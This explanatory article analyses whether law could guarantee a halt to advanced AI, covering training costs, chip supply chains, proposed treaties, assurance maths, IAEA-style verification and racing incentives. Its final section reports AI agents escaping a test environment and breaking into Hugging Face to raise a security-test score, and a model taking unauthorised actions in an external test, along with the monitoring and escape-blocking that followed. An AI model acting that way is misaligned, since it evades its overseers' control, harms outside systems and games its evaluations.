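# Can government regulation guarantee that advanced AI development is halted?

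## Background: how advanced AI is built and where the idea of stopping it comes from

Advanced AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at least as capable as the best existing systems. The term includes superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt its development by law, mostly because they fear that people could lose control of such systems or use them to kill on a large scale. Whether any law could ensure a halt is a separate question from whether a halt would be good, and it depends a good deal on what it takes to build these systems, who controls the equipment, and how easily a finished system spreads.

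### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous body of text from the fragments before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to reduce the errors. The remaining error is called the loss. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that scores well. This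 turns a text predictor into a system that solves science problems, writes code and answers politely.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and each answer takes a small amount of computation. Training and inference can use much the same chips, so an outside observer cannot tell from looking at a data center whether it is serving customers or training a new model.

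Engineers count the calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, convert operations into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for Nvidia's H800. At 25 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations on such chips needs about 112 million chip-hours, so 100,000 chips would finish it in roughly 47 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $225 million. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of about $120 million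 to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently, which raises the cost.

A current frontier training run takes about 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than that, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements that a forum user relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The largest models may have taken more.

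But the final training run is a small part of the total cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6 percent of it to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A rival who learns which ideas worked might therefore skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the final run, in which case high costs would do less to keep the field small. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

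Total spending on compute has grown very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which according to Epoch AI is triple the 2025 amount. Much of this money pays for data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool the chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre drawing a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and some outside forecasters expected both it and Anthropic to reach five or six by the end of 2026.

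Outsiders know only roughly how much computing power AI developers have, and an inspector enforcing a ban would need much more precise figures. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the computing power of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. Much of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

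The other main input is people. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware 47 to 67 percent. Epoch AI's rougher breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses lists $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The first set of figures covers the development of a model and the second covers a whole company, but in both, skilled labour is a large cost even compared with hardware. The workforces are small. In May 2026 Anthropic earned roughly $14 million in revenue per employee, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000 list.

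### Scarce chips, cheap copies

Very few firms can make the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market, and Google designs its own, but both rely on outside manufacturers. The most important by far is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data. This memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory accounted for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips in a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

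The concentration has ordinary commercial causes. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and falls behind within a few years unless its owner keeps investing, so only a company with enormous sales can afford one. The know-how takes decades to accumulate, and it does so in the firms that already have the orders. But the number of suppliers could grow, which would weaken any rule that relies on there being only a few. China is building its own supply chain and already makes AI chips with older equipment, in smaller numbers and with lower efficiency.

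A finished model, by contrast, is easy to copy because its weights are just a file. Producing a frontier model costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a good network connection in hours or less. Whoever has the file still needs chips to run it, but one well-equipped server can be enough, whereas training took tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

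### The idea of stopping a technology

People proposed stopping intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. In 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that humanity should proclaim "war to the death" upon machines before they could destroy it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) counts this as possibly the earliest such proposal.

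The modern argument dates from April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and especially that their products might become able to copy themselves. He argued that escaping into space would leave most people behind and might carry the problem along, and that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

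Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to give up developing biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then put into treaty form. By Joy's account, the United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but can then be duplicated easily, including by hostile states or terrorists. Model weights are also hard to create and easy to copy, so the analogy is stronger than it may have looked in 2000.

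The essay is weaker on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a rule. Joy held that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology was fairly easy to verify because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and radioactivity is easy to measure. Joy's three technologies were commercial from the start. Verifying them would require inspecting computer networks as well as buildings on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would also have to be willing to report their colleagues. Joy thought this was a difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem, but the essay gives little support for that view because it offers no design for such a system.

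The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. The two positions have framed the debate ever since. Kurzweil came to support some bans through what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which society gives up particular dangerous applications but continues to develop the general field.

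Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the range of proposals in a paper that circulated in 2013 and appeared in a physics journal in 2015. They focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, and judged regulation and relinquishment separately. They were "generally supportive" of regulating research. States had brought many technologies under international rules, and they thought an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. But they listed serious obstacles. One uncooperative country might be enough to undo the effort, and restraint by some could even give others a reason to speed up. Nobody had drawn a clear line between AGI and ordinary software. Researchers who thought the rules foolish would, at best, follow only the letter of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy conceded in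 their conclusion that these obstacles might make regulation infeasible.

They were more critical of relinquishment, dismissing such proposals as not viable. They found no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology, and no theoretical reason to expect one. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered examples in favour of relinquishment, such as Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s and China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s. They responded that Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy. Both renunciations lasted a long time, but neither was permanent, as a guaranteed halt would have to be.

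Parts of the survey are out of date. It relies on writers who expected AGI to need much less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon and so to be easy to develop in secret. So far, frontier training has instead needed data centres that use as much electricity as a city. One argument that was minor in the survey now looks more important. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Most later plans for enforcement start from some version of this point. However, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas, whom the survey cites for a proposal to outlaw more powerful hardware, had by then stopped believing that restricting hardware could work.

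The survey also reported a prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make the prospect of AGI obvious to the public and to governments. They worried that negotiating a treaty after that would take considerably longer than building the technology.

Something like that moment came with ChatGPT in November 2022 and its successor model GPT-4 the following March. Within days of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Under the letter's proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and cover all key actors, and governments would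 impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The proposal was for a delay, with development to resume under better safety rules.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) went further, providing the full text of a treaty under which states would prohibit AGI and superintelligence for both civilian and military purposes. Because such systems are hard to define in advance, the draft adds a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations that go into a model. Developing or using a model above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and developers of models between 10^21 and 10^24 would have to show that they were following safety rules. States would declare where their large concentrations of chips were and negotiate access for independent inspectors. They would also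 review the limits at least once a year, expecting to lower them as methods improved.

At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $2 million and one of 10^21 about $2,000. The ban would therefore apply to far more than the few companies at the frontier, and the lighter rules would apply even to university groups and hobbyists. The draft also postpones its hardest part, enforcement, since the states that sign it promise only to negotiate in good faith over an agency to enforce it. That agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, also includes a cap but puts much more emphasis on tracking the chips.

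As of December 2026, no law or treaty in force halts the development of advanced AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still a bill. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI asked for something milder than a ban, saying that development needs to slow down, despite objections from President Donald Trump. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wants outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and, as the most difficult step, an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributes the preference for slowing down over pausing to a fatalistic view in the industry that somebody will invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite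 pause is impractical. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three drawbacks of basing limits on loss.

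## What it would mean to guarantee a halt

Proposals since 2000 range from Joy's lasting relinquishment to the open letter's six-month pause, and people use "halt", "ban" and "pause" loosely for most of them. The proposals differ in whom they bind, what they forbid and how long they last.

A halt is an outcome in which no one anywhere develops AI beyond a set level for as long as the rule lasts. A ban is a rule against going beyond that level. It may apply in only one country, and people may break it, so a ban may not produce a halt. A pause is a ban with an end date or a condition for lifting it. A slowdown lets development continue more slowly. A delay is also an outcome, in which development reaches a given level later than it otherwise would. Almost any rule that hampers developers causes some delay, but a halt requires a rule that covers everyone able to build the forbidden system and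 that all of them obey.

By these definitions, the open letter asked for a short halt at the level of GPT-4. Miotti's draft treaty aims for a longer halt, but it binds only the states that sign, so it would produce a halt only if every capable state joined. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. The international speed limit that Amodei wants is a slowdown.

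The capability level at which a halt applies matters as much as how long it lasts. A law that banned only superintelligence would let companies keep improving their models for some time before it stopped anything. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets the limit earlier, at "catastrophically dangerous" systems. These include systems that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett also argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, at least if a government wants to be very sure of the result. A government that can accept more doubt needs much less monitoring. A definition of a guaranteed halt must therefore also state how sure the government needs to be.

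### Certainty and assurance

In the strictest sense, guaranteeing a halt means making a breach impossible. No law can do that, because people can still break a law that threatens penalties and authorises officials to seize equipment. Even if governments destroyed every advanced chip, people would still know how to make more. Every plan for a halt would fail this standard, as laws against murder do, so it cannot be used to tell a good plan from a bad one.

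A more useful standard is assurance, the probability that a halt holds over a stated period. A complete claim includes a level of AI, a period and a probability. An example is "there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next 50 years." One can then ask what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

The answer depends on the breach rate, written h(t). This is the chance per year, at time t, that someone develops the forbidden system, given that nobody has done so yet. Statisticians call such a rate a hazard, and the formula that follows is the one that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, uses for human survival. Over a very short time dt, the halt has a chance of 1 − h(t)dt of surviving. To last for T years it must survive every such interval, so the chances multiply, and in the limit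 their product is

assurance over T years = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the total hazard that builds up over the period. If the chance of a breach is the same every year, at p, the formula becomes (1 − p)^T. Some values:

| Chance of a breach each year | Holds for 10 years | Holds for 50 years | Holds for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
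| 0.02% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

A system of enforcement that works 99 years out of 100 sounds strict, but it has only a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years. To be 99 percent sure of 50 years, the yearly chance must be about 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. There is a shortcut for high levels of assurance: divide the total risk you can accept by the number of years. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Rethinking National Security*, makes the same kind of calculation for nuclear war. A risk of 1 in 500 each year looks remote, but over a life of 80 years it comes to nearly 1 in 6. (Simple addition gives 16 percent and the exact formula just under 15.)

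Confirming a breach rate as low as 1 in 5,000 a year from experience would be very hard. If a halt had held for 50 years, the usual statistical standard would let us conclude only that the rate was probably below about 6 percent a year, because a rate of 5.8 percent would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. Showing by the same standard that the rate is below 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000, would take about 15,000 years without a breach. Any claim of 99 percent assurance would therefore have to rest mainly on an analysis of how a breach could happen and what would stop it.

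### Adding up the actors

The breach rate applies to the whole world, so it has to include everyone who might break the rule. If they act independently, their rates add:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + hₙ(t)

Even if 100 companies, agencies and groups each had only a 0.01 percent chance per year of building the forbidden system, together they would have about a 1 percent chance per year. The chance that the halt lasts 50 years would again be 61 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require cutting each one's chance to about 1 in 500,000 per year.

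The total also depends heavily on those most likely to break the rule. If 99 of the 100 never break it and one has a 1 percent chance of doing so each year, the total is almost the same. Good average compliance is therefore weak evidence that a halt will hold.

A halt is less likely to last if the number of actors able to breach it grows. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilization in which many independent actors each have a small yearly chance of using a technology that would end it. If a civilization has even odds of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of such actors, it has even odds of lasting only about 190 years when that number grows by 1 percent a year. For AI, the number of actors able to breach a halt depends mostly on what a breach costs. Few organisations can now afford a frontier training run, but many more could if it cost a hundredth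 as much.

### When a delay becomes prevention

Suppose a law cuts a constant breach rate from 5 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The average wait for a breach rises from 20 years to 200, and the chance of going 50 years without one rises from 8 percent to 78 percent. But the chance of going 1,000 years without a breach is still below 1 percent, and it approaches zero over longer periods.

Hellman's late Cold War essay *Nuclear War* explains this with Russian roulette. Someone who plays every day with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver will soon die. With one bullet in 600 chambers, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long but will still eventually die from playing. Hellman concluded that freezing or halving nuclear arsenals would not make nuclear war any less inevitable, and that even abolishing them would not be enough while people knew how to build new ones.

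It is mathematically correct that any constant annual risk above zero makes a breach certain in the long run, but calling the breach "inevitable" can mislead when no date is given. At 0.02 percent a year, the average wait is 5,000 years, and few laws are meant to last that long. Over a fixed period, a low enough constant rate counts as prevention for most purposes.

For a halt to have a real chance of holding forever, the yearly risk of a breach must fall towards zero fast enough that the total risk over all future years stays finite. *Survival Strategies* (2008) works this out for the case where each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's. The total risk is then the same as that of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting rate. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of a breach in its first year and the risk falls by a tenth every year, b is 0.9 and the total risk is the same as that of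 ten years at 1 percent. The ban then has about a 90 percent chance of never failing. In medical statistics, the equivalent of that chance is the cure fraction, the share of patients who never relapse.

A yearly chance of a breach that falls towards zero may not be enough to guarantee a halt. If the chance is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the sum of these chances grows without limit and the halt is certain to fail eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the overall chance of a breach would take about 10^30 years to reach 50 percent. For a ban that people might actually pass, the total risk over the next several decades matters much more than whether the sum converges.

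### Where the simple model can go wrong

Adding up each actor's chance of breaking the rule can overstate or understate the total risk, because failures often have a common cause. If ten laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule in a given year, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6 percent. The chance is only 1 percent if they would all break it in the same circumstances, such as after a treaty collapses.

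Safeguards are less reliable together if a single event can disable several of them. Suppose that a violator must get past three safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the violator succeeds one time in a thousand. If there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that disables all three, such as a government expelling the inspectors, the violator's chance rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times as high. Barnett's survey of how governments could lose control of AI suggests that failures are often linked. For example, the discovery of ways to train a model across many small sites does more damage when there are chips that nobody can locate. States that refuse inspection weaken every method of tracking hardware.

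The exponential formula does not assume independence, because h(t) already takes into account that nobody has breached the halt so far. But h(t) is hard to estimate, and doubt about the estimate also reduces assurance. Suppose officials are 90 percent confident that their system is perfect, but see a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw and lets through breaches at 1 percent a year. Their assurance over 50 years is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.61, or about 96 percent. To get to 99 percent, they would have to find out whether the flaw exists, because making the system stricter in the case where it already works would not raise their assurance.

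A constant rate is also unrealistic because a ban changes with age. It might become stronger as investors put their money elsewhere, skilled researchers retire or change fields, inspectors gain experience, and a generation grows up thinking of the forbidden work as disreputable. But it might also become weaker as chips spread, methods improve, and the people who remember why the ban exists die. Gan finds that a pause between rivals becomes harder to sustain as their stock of computing power grows. A breach rate that stays at 0.1 percent a year gives 95 percent assurance over 50 years, but one that starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 10 percent a year gives only about 30 percent. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger for AI. However, Barnett thinks several of the harmful changes, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible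 to reverse, which is a reason to worry more about the growing rate.

Many supporters of a halt want it to last only until researchers have made advanced AI safe. A temporary halt is easier to guarantee. Plan A's pause lasts five years, and it would have a 99 percent chance of holding if the yearly chance of a breach were 0.2 percent, ten times the yearly chance that a 50-year halt could allow for the same assurance. At 1 percent a year, the pause would still have a 95 percent chance of holding.

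Nobody knows how long the safety work would take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. If the halt has no fixed end, it succeeds only if the safety problem is solved before someone breaches the halt. If the solution has a constant yearly rate s and a breach has a constant yearly rate h, the chance that the solution comes first is s/(s + h). At 5 percent a year for the solution and 1 percent for a breach, this is 83 percent. With the same solution rate, a 99 percent chance would require a breach rate of about 0.05 percent a year.

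A temporary halt could also last its full term and still fail in its purpose, since models already in use might cause a catastrophe in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a condition under which waiting lowers the total danger from AI, which is separate from the chance that somebody breaks the rule. Let w be the present monthly hazard from existing systems, A the hazard that would build up over the rest of development, and m the monthly rate at which safety research reduces hazard. A pause helps only if mA is greater than w. If research removes about 5 percent of the hazard each month and A is 1, equivalent to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, then a pause helps as long as the hazard from existing systems is below about 5 percent a month.

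### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on assurance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to turn similar ideas into working rules. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its technical goal is to detect the diversion of a specified amount of material within a specified time and with a specified probability, and it does not promise that no state will ever build a bomb.

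The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These figures are larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

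The time allowed for detection depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for material in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary sets standard detection goals of one month for unirradiated material that is directly usable in weapons, three months for such material in irradiated form, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or conversion in a reactor. The one-month goal is longer than the quickest conversion time, so an inspector could meet it and still arrive too late. The goal is not shorter because, according to an IAEA (1983) booklet on safeguards, a full inventory of a processing plant often takes longer than 7 to 10 days and the plant has to shut down while it is done.

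For the probability, the 2001 glossary uses 90 percent as a "high" level and 20 percent as a "low" one, and the current edition adds a medium level of 50 percent. Inspectors reach these levels by choosing how many items to measure. If a store holds N similar containers, a diverter would need to take material from D of them, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it, the number to check is approximately

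n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose there are 100 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. Someone who wants to divert 8 kilograms must empty four of them. Inspectors who check 6 containers have a 20 percent chance of picking at least one empty one. Checking 44 raises the chance to 90 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes another 25 checks, for a total of 69. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every empty container they measure.

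The agency acknowledges that such figures are incomplete. "No system is able to detect diversion with 100% certainty," its 1983 booklet states. Inspectors could calculate the probability of detecting diversion through material accounting, but they had no satisfactory way to calculate what cameras and seals added, so they had no overall detection probability for a plant that used both. They also had no right to search a country for unreported sites. Inspectors can now visit more locations in states that have accepted an agreement called an additional protocol. The agency's current glossary still describes the deterrent effect of inspections as "essentially non-quantifiable".

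As a result, the agency states its yearly conclusions about countries in words, with two levels of assurance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of hidden material or activities, which doesn't prove that there were none.

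A detection probability is also different from assurance that a halt will hold. It gives the chance that inspectors notice a diversion if one takes place. To get a breach rate, one also needs the yearly chance a that somebody tries, and the chance f that a violator succeeds despite being caught. With detection probability d,

h = a × [(1 − d) + d × f]

If there is a 1 percent chance of an attempt each year, inspectors catch 90 percent of attempts, and governments stop every attempt that is caught, the breach rate is 0.1 percent a year and assurance, the chance of no breach, is 95 percent over 50 years. If governments stop only half of the attempts caught, assurance falls to 76 percent. Deterrence lowers a, the yearly chance of an attempt, which the agency cannot measure. Enforcement raises f, the share of caught attempts that are stopped, but the IAEA has no power to stop a violator by force.

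An AI inspectorate could copy this structure. Its significant quantity might be a number of chips, and its detection time might be how long those chips need for a forbidden training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 47 days, so inspectors would have only weeks to find it. A cluster of 10,000 would take ten times as long, giving them more than a year. AI inspectors could not be completely confident either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, finds that they could not fully rule out a hidden site with the power of 100,000 H100 chips, though it would be difficult to conceal.

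The IAEA uses the same nuclear quantities today as it did in 1983 (8, 25 and 75 kilograms), because the physics of a bomb does not change. A limit on AI chips would be hard to keep fixed in the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the size of cluster inspectors need to watch would shrink about threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that pace, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 400 within five years.

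## The argument that only regulation can come close to certainty

Nuclear inspectors can enter a plant because a state has agreed to let them in, and AI inspectors would need similar legal powers. A halt might also come about with no law at all, if companies held back, researchers refused the work or the technology stalled. Those who argue that only regulation could make a halt nearly certain reason as follows:

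1. Several companies and states can build advanced AI, or soon will be able to.
2. Each of them has strong reasons to build it.
3. If some hold back, the others can carry on.
4. Only a body with the power to coerce can stop those who do not want to stop.
5. So near-certain prevention needs law, backed by force, in every place where someone could build such a system.

To refute the conclusion, a critic would have to find a way other than regulation to halt development that people could count on in advance. A halt that came about by luck would not refute it, because the conclusion is about how sure people can be that a halt will happen.

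### Several developers, each with reasons to build

Few people dispute that there are several capable developers. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also counts thousands of start-ups, academic groups and open-source projects, which no pause could fully cover. That overstates the problem for now, because hardly any of them could pay for a frontier training run. But the argument holds even with only two developers, if one will carry on after the other stops.

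The reasons to build advanced AI are partly commercial. Fudan University puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion after a funding round in May 2026. The company has since told investors of a possible $30 trillion market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) cites that figure as a reason to doubt that Anthropic will restrain itself. Roughly 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Governments also have reasons to build it. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian states do not set the rules.

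Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, disputes that these reasons must win. In an arms race, each side does better by arming whatever the other does. But nobody gains by winning a race to build something that kills the winner. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, illustrates this with a game for two players. Building costs a player one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The average payoffs to a player are:

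| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so both can hold back without anyone forcing them to. Below 45 percent, building is the better choice even when the rival holds back. Above 90 percent, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

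Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. Suppose the disaster means a loss of 100 units. Building alone is now worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 8 percent. But if the rival is already building, the player still does better by building too unless the chance is above 90 percent, because the rival's project can cause the disaster anyway. Fear can therefore keep everyone from building only as long as each player expects the others not to build.

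A developer's incentive to race also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. But opinions vary widely, and a halt has to restrain the most optimistic developer as well as the typical one. A developer who puts the chance at one in a thousand has the same incentives as in an ordinary arms race.

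### When only some hold back

A company that stops on its own gives up its lead without ending development. Anthropic conceded in its June report that a pause by one laboratory could start immediately but would mainly change who is in front. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a passage Grace quotes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

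The delay could be longer than that. Suppose six developers each have a 5 percent chance per year of building a forbidden system. On average, one of them builds it in just under four years. If five of them stop for good, the average wait rises to 20 years. The sixth might also slow down, since it could no longer learn from the leaders which ideas work. But if its chance stays at 5 percent per year, it has an 8 percent chance of going 50 years without building the system.

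To do better, somebody must be able to stop the sixth developer against its will. Some banks, for comparison, have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that these supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem, but a regulator with legal powers can order the company to stop, and can fine it or close it if it refuses.

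The argument shows that stopping unwilling developers takes force, but not that the force must be law. A state could also stop its rivals by bombing their data centers. The case for law is that people can know the rule beforehand and have a chance to obey it. A more serious difficulty is that no authority stands above the United States or China as a government stands above a company. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, describes the task as governments stopping corporations and then agreeing to stop themselves. Such an agreement is voluntary restraint again, although states can inspect one another and threaten consequences in ways that companies cannot.

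Aguirre argues that a ban on superintelligence would have to be international because developers could get round a local ban by moving. But while the best chips come from a handful of firms, development may be possible in only a few places. Aguirre expects checks on a global compute limit to need the cooperation of only a few large companies. Grace adds that countries could arrive at similar laws separately, because no government wants to lose power to machines it cannot control. A treaty signed by every state may therefore be unnecessary at first, but development will become possible in more places as more countries learn to make chips.

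### Voluntary restraint in 2026

The companies had unusually good reasons to restrain themselves in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, but it dropped that promise during the year. The June report contained a more conditional offer, in which Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it, but the means of verifying it did not yet exist. The report warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

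Five days later Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's analysis treats this as evidence that leading firms will not slow down voluntarily, and notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the report. The releases did not break the offer, since nobody else had paused. But such an offer restrains no one until its conditions are met, and each company can wait for the others to pause first.

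Events that summer provided a better test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to raise their score on a security test. Later that month Anthropic reported two incidents of its own, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, an article for Fortune magazine, that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

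So companies can stop, at least for a few weeks and even while preparing to sell shares. OpenAI used the time to introduce monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. But each company chose for itself what to pause and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that these were "ad hoc decisions" and that the industry needed pacing that others could predict and verify.

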